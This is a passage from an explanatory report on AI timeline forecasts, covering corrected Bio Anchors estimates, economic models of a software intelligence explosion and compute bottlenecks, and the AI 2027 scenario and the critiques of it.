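
The comparison is a little unfair on spending, because Cotra expected a rapid rise before 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a fuller comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. He found that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but measured growth was 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

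Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not test their ideas on it directly. Progress on the most advanced systems was faster than in the image study, perhaps because more easy improvements to those systems remained.

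The rate is still uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026 in how efficiently developers can match GPT-2's ability to predict text, or about 2.5-fold a year. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than sixfold a year.

If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, a $1 billion training run in 2025 had an effective compute of about 10^29. With the growth rates corrected to a combined 10.7-fold a year, effective compute in the worked example reaches 3 × 10^34 in 2030 instead of 2045. The earlier date requires dropping the thousandfold limit on algorithmic gains, which algorithms would have reached in 2026. Crox also got 2030 when he ran Davidson's model with the measured rates.

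### What could slow the growth of compute

Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. Capital may be the first limit reached. If the cost of the largest training run rises 2.5-fold a year from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach about $100 billion in 2030 and $1 trillion in 2032. Cotra expected spending to level off at around $200 billion, which this trend would pass before the end of 2030. Davidson expected spending to keep doubling every three years until it reached about 1% of the world economy.

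Chip production also limits how fast training compute can grow. A developer can quickly enlarge its training runs by using a bigger share of the world's chips, but only until that share is large. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share could still rise 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and that by 2030 only a 10-fold to 100-fold increase would be left. After that, training runs can grow only as fast as manufacturers build factories and improve their chips. In his simple estimate, this slows the growth of effective compute from about fivefold to 2.5-fold a year.

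Aschenbrenner projected that the largest computing cluster of 2030 might cost over $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. He thought the United States could supply that power by burning more natural gas. But power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so a shortage of electricity could delay a cluster even if investors had the money.

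If spending in the corrected example stops growing at the start of 2028 while chips and algorithms keep improving at the measured rates, the crossing moves only from 2030 to late 2031. If algorithmic progress also slows to Cotra's rate, the crossing moves to 2035. Spending growth and algorithmic progress could well slow together, because algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

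### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the anchors are too far apart to be informative, since the highest median is ten trillion times the lowest. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. Astral Codex Ten adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the overall median.

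Karnofsky's defence works better for late dates than for early ones. Cotra gave transformative AI only about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, which now looks much too low. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research attributed this partly to overconfidence, because Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for the rates at which chips and algorithms improved.

Yudkowsky rejected the approach and expected transformative AI sooner, because he thought researchers would find a new method before anybody could afford to train it with the old one. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change had happened by 2026, and progress had continued to follow measurable trends. Yudkowsky still seems to have been right that 2050 was too late, though mainly because existing methods improved quickly.

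The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. His main concern was the assumption that chips would keep improving, but he also pointed to the weak evidence on algorithms, which turned out to be the more serious problem. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked whether he had chosen values to match his intuition. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuition, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe.

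Better measurements of growth cannot settle how much compute transformative AI requires. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is already too low, because AI can do tasks that take people hours but has not yet transformed the world. But Cotra defines the horizon as how long training must wait for feedback, and a model with fast feedback may still learn to do long tasks. A better test of an anchor is whether effective compute passes it without transformative AI appearing. At the measured rates, effective compute will pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 in about 2027 and the medium-horizon median in 2030.

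## The argument over whether self-improvement can sustain itself, 2008 to 2026

Davidson and Aschenbrenner both expected AI to make AI research much faster. Their forecasts depend on whether, as AI improves, the amount of research it can do grows faster than the amount needed to find each further improvement. If the amount needed grows faster, progress slows down even when AI does all the work.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

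Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one small project might find a few deep insights, build an AI that could rewrite itself, and leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or less. Hanson thought that powerful AI would need many small innovations and a lot of knowledge. Many companies would supply and trade these, so he expected the whole economy to speed up together. Neither had measurements of how hard AI was to improve, and they argued mostly from analogies with evolution and economic history. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky's writing of 2001 and 2008 with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

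In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the disputed quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the extra thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. It can use that gain to make the next improvement, and the question is whether the gains grow or shrink. His main evidence was that the evolution of modern humans from early hominids had not required exponentially more selection, which suggested that the returns did not diminish steeply.

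Bostrom wrote the question as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Thorstad explains:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose AI does all the design work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt = kI, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. In Bostrom's explosive case, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so dI/dt = kI² and intelligence reaches infinity at a definite date.

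He supported the explosive case with Moore's law. If computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months while research effort stayed roughly constant, the effort needed for each unit of capacity must have fallen as capacity rose.

### The model and its threshold

More recent models replace intelligence with something easier to measure, the efficiency of AI software. They start from the economists' equation for ideas in the first section:

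dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the efficiency of the software, L is research labour, λ reflects duplicated work, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δL^λ A^(−β). While humans do the research, this rate stays steady only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. Each doubling of the workforce then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is called the return to research, and in principle it can be estimated from past growth in the number of researchers and in software efficiency.

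Once AI supplies all the labour, L equals the available compute, C, times A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. Solomonoff's 1985 equations had the same feedback, but with β equal to zero.

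Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates both outcomes with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. In one case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and in the other, 1.5 times as many.

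| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, first case | Months taken | Papers needed, second case | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, where the returns to research are about 0.6, the difficulty triples while the workforce only doubles, so progress fizzles. In the second, where the returns are about 1.7, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doubling times add up to no more than eight months, however many doublings there are.

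Self-improvement that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as efficient in under a year, even as progress slowed. With a return of 3, the same five doublings take about ten weeks.

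The return determines whether growth speeds up, but not by how much. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the return is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the return is still 2, but each doubling takes 87% as long. Starting from a first doubling of one month, the model reaches infinity after 3.4 months in the first case and 7.7 months in the second.

### Estimates of the return

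Eth and Davidson took most of their estimates from Epoch AI, which had compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort in several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of the return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

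Most of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, which they considered the most relevant, the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. The image-recognition figure also measures how efficiently developers can train a system, while the model depends on how efficiently they can run one.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted such figures for shortages of compute and for AI getting smarter as well as more numerous. They estimated a return between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They expected an initial jump from automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8, and estimated a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating, at least at first.

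They also gave a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Much of this compression comes from the initial jump in speed. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain in effective compute, or ten doublings. If software had been doubling every six months and became eight times as fast, ten doublings would take about seven and a half months with no further acceleration. At a return of 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last, so the feedback adds speed only gradually.

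In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found higher returns for language models than for image recognition when they measured research effort by the number of published papers. But they doubted the data, because counting papers on language ignores ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on connections between layers that researchers first developed for computer vision. Similarly, counting staff and chips at OpenAI leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise the estimated return.

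They had two deeper objections to the model. First, economists designed it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but forecasters apply it to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a few years. Second, the model sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. It implies that a large enough workforce would produce any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

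### Whether chips would hold it back

Every calculation so far counts labour as the only input to research. AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and the supply of chips hardly grows in a software-only intelligence explosion.

Ho and Whitfill estimated that from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold a year, and the efficiency of language models threefold a year. They guessed that compute made up two-thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs by their shares of spending gives a return of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. But if compute contributes two-thirds of research effort and its supply is fixed, a growing workforce increases only the remaining third. The return is then a third as large, or about 0.3, and all their other estimates also fall below 1.

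That calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can. They wrote research effort, F, as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the table, compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1. Labour then increases by a factor of a million while compute stays fixed.

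| σ | Research effort with a million times the labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | β below 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | (1−γ)λ above β |
| 2 | About 250,000 | λ above β |

When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour raises research effort only to a fixed ceiling. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

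They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and companies responded by using much more compute per employee, as expected if the two inputs replace each other easily. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which is high enough to make a software-only explosion possible.

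The second version of the calculation gave the opposite result. As the leading models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the scale of the leading models. Chips had become cheaper, but the cost of each such experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

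The data don't show which version is right. The first uses better measurements, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer. The second depends heavily on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, a fraction taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. They call the earlier study's results inconclusive.

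In reply to the bottleneck objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. Whether this helps depends on the size of the experiments. If the same algorithms make the leading models effectively larger, an experiment near their scale still takes the same share of a company's chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that the company then can't run any more of these experiments than before. Better algorithms ease the bottleneck only if small experiments are informative about large models, and if AI gets better than people at drawing conclusions from them.

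There is some evidence that small experiments miss much of the progress in training algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that these algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many new algorithms work only with more compute, an AI that invented them on a fixed stock of chips would gain little. But researchers may have looked for algorithms suited to large training runs because they knew that compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

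Ho and Whitfill would like companies to test this directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Only a few companies have enough chips to run such tests at the largest scale.

### Thorstad's objections

In 2024, Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt that intelligence could grow explosively for long. He thinks the forecast is so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that physical limits will constrain growth, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

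His evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find comes from other industries. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing research effort 18-fold. He argues that this difficulty lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them, so AI researchers would face it too.

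The recent models already include this difficulty as β, and Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders account for it. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and on this point his chip example weakens his argument. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so the return to research was about 5. If chips had designed their own successors, and design labour had been the only input that mattered, progress would have accelerated sharply.

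The same figures weaken Thorstad's criticism that Bostrom wrongly assumed constant research effort. Thorstad is right that effort rose, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit of capacity, and each doubling of capacity adds twice as many units as the last. Correcting for the 18-fold rise in effort lowers the exponent in Bostrom's equation from 2 to about 1.8, which still leads to infinity. Thorstad's other criticism, that Bostrom treated the capacity of computers as if it were their intelligence, is more damaging.

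Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. If intelligence rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of computing power, even a trillionfold gain in efficiency provides only about forty doublings.

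Forecasters can avoid this problem by counting researchers, but then they predict only more machine labour. Ho and Whitfill write that unlimited copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little. Forecasters lack a measurement of how much more research a smarter AI does than a larger number of less intelligent ones.

Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be made faster and the rest cannot, so it can never run more than ten times as fast as before. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would be enough to alarm many people. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

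Thorstad's physical limits concern mainly chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, more energy would overheat them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. A software-only explosion would not need better chips, but software must have limits too. Eth and Davidson agree that such limits exist and say nobody knows how far they lie above the first fully automated researchers.

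Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's argument that an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As an example, Chalmers said that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that the example concerns skill at design, which Chalmers confused with intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design computers.

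Whether the forecast needs extraordinary evidence depends on how strong a claim it makes. Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will soon exceed the best humans by as much as humans exceed mice. Davidson and Houlden make a weaker claim and give it a probability. Their estimates offer some support for a burst of rapid progress, but nobody has comparable evidence that growth would continue for many orders of magnitude.

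### Growth that never becomes infinite

In the standard model, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. In August 2026 Ord showed that this is a result of the particular equation. Suppose that the speed of progress can be any positive function of capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

The time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A). Adding these times together gives the time it takes to go from the starting level, A₀, to infinity:

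t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is A², the integral is finite and growth becomes infinite. If f(A) is A, the integral is infinite and growth is an ordinary exponential. Some functions between these two, such as A log A, produce growth that outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity. Moravec had found much the same boundary in 2003. Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A because they share ideas. Their total output would then be A log A.

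This range is narrow when growth is continuous. It becomes much wider once the model includes the time that each round of improvement takes, because an AI cannot help to build its successor until it exists itself. If n counts the rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) equals A² and capability starts at 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. At three months per round, these five rounds take 15 months. Capability stays finite at every date in the version with rounds, but in the continuous version it would become infinite after three months.

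Growth can become infinite only if the rounds get shorter without limit. Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

- The times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings of 1996 meet both conditions, since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … is 4. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time is infinite, but it grows so slowly that a million rounds would fit into about 14 years. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and growth becomes infinite even when the gain in round n is only 1/n.

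Whether growth is finite or infinite can matter little in practice. In that last example, capability becomes infinite after about a hundred years. Someone living through it would see much slower progress than in the example with fixed three-month rounds, where capability never becomes infinite but rises more than three-million-fold in 15 months.

The length of a round still matters because it limits how fast progress can become. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades to produce a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months to produce a better way of training models, and seconds to change the software around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones kept going too. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could keep shortening training runs, but Ord expects every loop to have some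 minimum length.

He therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their rounds take. Doubling time, the more familiar measure, can mislead because it mixes the length of a round with the size of the gain. A one-second round that doubles capability and a two-second round that quadruples it have the same doubling time.

Rising growth rates can also mislead. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, then under the standard model this would suggest that the measure was on course to reach infinity at a finite date. The same pattern also fits e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date but would still grow more than a thousandfold in the first year.

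Some measures could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, this time is infinite, while the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, could also become infinite. AI would then handle that kind of task perfectly, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

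### Other ways for AI to improve itself

The estimates of the return to research cover only improvements to software. Genewein and colleagues, a group mostly at Google DeepMind, describe three kinds of recursive improvement:

- AI improves the code and designs of later systems, including their chips.
- AI produces material that later systems can learn from or use, such as proofs, tools and training examples.
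- Groups of AI systems divide up their work and specialise, which frees resources for a larger group and further specialisation.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is an example of the second kind. It reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same. Human abilities grew mainly through the second and third kinds, because culture and cooperation change much faster than genes. AI systems can rewrite their own code, so the first kind may matter more for them.

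AlphaZero could also learn from the result of each game, a clear signal of success that a general self-improving AI would lack. Genewein and colleagues consider the absence of such a signal one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Nobody has a fast, reliable test of general intelligence that would still work on systems more capable than the test's designers. Without one, a system might keep making changes that raise its scores but make it worse.

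They conclude that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, need explosively growing resources to continue, or lead to very rapid growth. They hope researchers can find regular patterns in early data that predict where progress will level off.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop was already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in so many ways.

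Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

1. The return to research.
2. The increase in research effort from more capable AI.
3. The increase in capability from more efficient algorithms.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. For capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and rises by about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. To keep the loop going, each 4.5-point gain must double the amount of research done, or add roughly 15% more research per point.

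Nobody has measured the second quantity directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's staff more recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham's group thinks even 9% is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and coding is only part of research.

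The margin is less secure than it looks. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the benefit of each additional point has been rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the benefit would be 19% a point. The threshold is also uncertain, because they cite another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. If research inputs still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold only about 7%. But inputs may have grown faster as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

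Their result is therefore weak evidence that the loop could not sustain itself in mid-2026, before METR's more direct measurements that autumn. It is little help in predicting 2027. They also expect that any acceleration might come in spurts. If AI speeds up only some parts of the work, the other parts soon take most of the time. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

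An acceleration could also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making an algorithm run faster. Progress on these tasks may be enough to sustain self-improvement even if progress in other work stays slow. Mathematics and software would then advance very quickly, with much smaller effects on the rest of the economy. But a narrow system might discover a far more efficient way to learn, which would speed up everything else.

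Investment creates another feedback loop, which is slower but doesn't depend on software alone. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, and companies spend the money on chips and data that make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could produce self-sustaining acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so on its own. Governments and the public can also interrupt the investment loop more easily. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

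## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions, April 2025 to August 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a story in which AI research becomes self-sustaining. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI assistants of 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. It has two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful AI continues and one in which people slow it down. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They made the story as concrete as they could so that readers could check years later who had been right.

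*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines and dates four milestones in the takeoff. The dates below are from the scenario's race ending.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Speed of software research, compared with humans alone | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human at all the coding in AI research, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
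| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all of AI research | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far surpass the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far surpass the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

Under the full definition of a superhuman coder, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 such coders for every human engineer it employs, and each must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. "Far surpass" means that the AI is about twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

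Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold but research only fivefold. People would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next. They based the 25-fold figure mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios.

These speed-ups are how more than a century of research fits into one year. Suppose that a stage would take humans P years, and that the speed-up rises from a to b by the same percentage with each equal step of progress. The stage then takes

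P × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a) years

The first stage takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.4 years, and the next two take about 0.3 and 0.16 years. The three stages together take about ten months, whereas humans alone would need 118 years.

The full simulation put superintelligence in April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder. Its 80% range ran from June 2027 to after 2100, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the last stage might take humans anywhere from 2.4 to a million years. They assumed training compute would not grow, so this is a forecast of a software-only intelligence explosion. In December 2025 they added a warning that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

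### From time horizons to a date

The takeoff forecast starts in March 2027 because a separate forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), gave that as a plausible date for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's measurements of the time horizon, but required success 80% of the time instead of the 50% used for METR's headline figure. By that standard, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the average doubling time of seven months since 2019 and about 3.5 months since 2024.

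They then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time. Lifland thought six months might be enough for a company's real work, but chose ten years to allow for the difference between that work and METR's test tasks. The table applies these central figures from March 2025, before any adjustments.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
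|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Lifland: 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland's date shifts by three years depending on which curve is used. He gave the accelerating curve a 45% chance, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. They reasoned that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

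They added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up the research as it improved. After these adjustments, both got a median of 2027.

Their second method started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and added time for each skill the tasks don't measure. It gave Lifland a median of 2028 and Jurkovic a median of 2027. After allowing for factors outside the two models, such as politics and the wider economy, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028.

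The AI 2027 authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. AI could take decades longer than expected but cannot arrive in the past, and this long tail of late dates makes the median later than the most likely year. When Lifland corrected the first method in May 2025, for example, its most likely year was 2027 but its median was February 2029.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for it was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Both had revised their forecasts much more in earlier years. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, while Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

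### The objection to the accelerating curve

In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. Lifland and his colleagues answered it in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The most important objection was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

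4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds in 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they expect doublings to get easier as AI becomes more capable, not just as time passes. This answers the objection about nanoseconds but does not justify the figure of 10%. The forecasters admitted they had spent little time comparing curves, and they agreed with titotal that many curves fit the past measurements and lead to very different futures.

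They still argued for some acceleration, and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite level of ability.

A simple model that readers discussed with the authors on the AI Futures Project's blog shows how this could happen. In it, an AI begins a task 10 points ahead of a person, who then gains one point an hour. If the AI gains 0.9 points an hour, the person catches up after 100 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI gains 0.99 points an hour, its horizon is 1,000 hours. If it gains a full point an hour, the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite even though the AI has improved only slightly.

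A physicist who commented on the blog was not persuaded, arguing that results do not usually rise in a straight line with time, because extra effort brings diminishing returns and results eventually reach a ceiling. The physicist also argued that a programmer might do only ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI with a finite horizon could surpass every human. Chess programs have kept improving at a steady rate since they passed the best players.

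Both sides could be right about whether a time horizon can become infinite, since they partly disagree about what a horizon means. The forecast date for a superhuman coder depends on whether the horizon starts doubling much faster before it reaches the level such a coder needs. METR had too few measurements in 2025 to settle that.

The critique also exposed a programming error. The code set AI's speed-up of software research at 1.1 times in 2025 and 8.5 times at the superhuman coder milestone. Halfway to the milestone, it used the geometric mean, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and that gives a speed-up of about 1.9. When titotal ran the faulty version backwards, it implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years.

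Fixing the error delayed the first method's median by nine months. That fix and other corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500 but rejected titotal's verdict that the model was bad.

These corrections almost doubled the expected wait, from 28 months to 55. Lifland's overall forecast held up better. He had put it at 2030 from the start, partly to allow for mistakes in the model.

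### FutureSearch's slower forecast

Forecasters at FutureSearch who had worked on the timelines forecast also challenged it. They used the second method and got a median of 2032, or 2033 after allowing for other factors. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explained the gap by comparing how many months each side allowed for the obstacles remaining after AI mastered RE-Bench.

| Remaining obstacle | Average of Lifland and Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
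|---|---|---|
| Handling very large bodies of code | 3 months | 11 months |
| Working without tests or scores to check progress | 4.5 months | 18.3 months |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 4.3 months | 14.7 months |
| Total | 18.3 months | 57.5 months |

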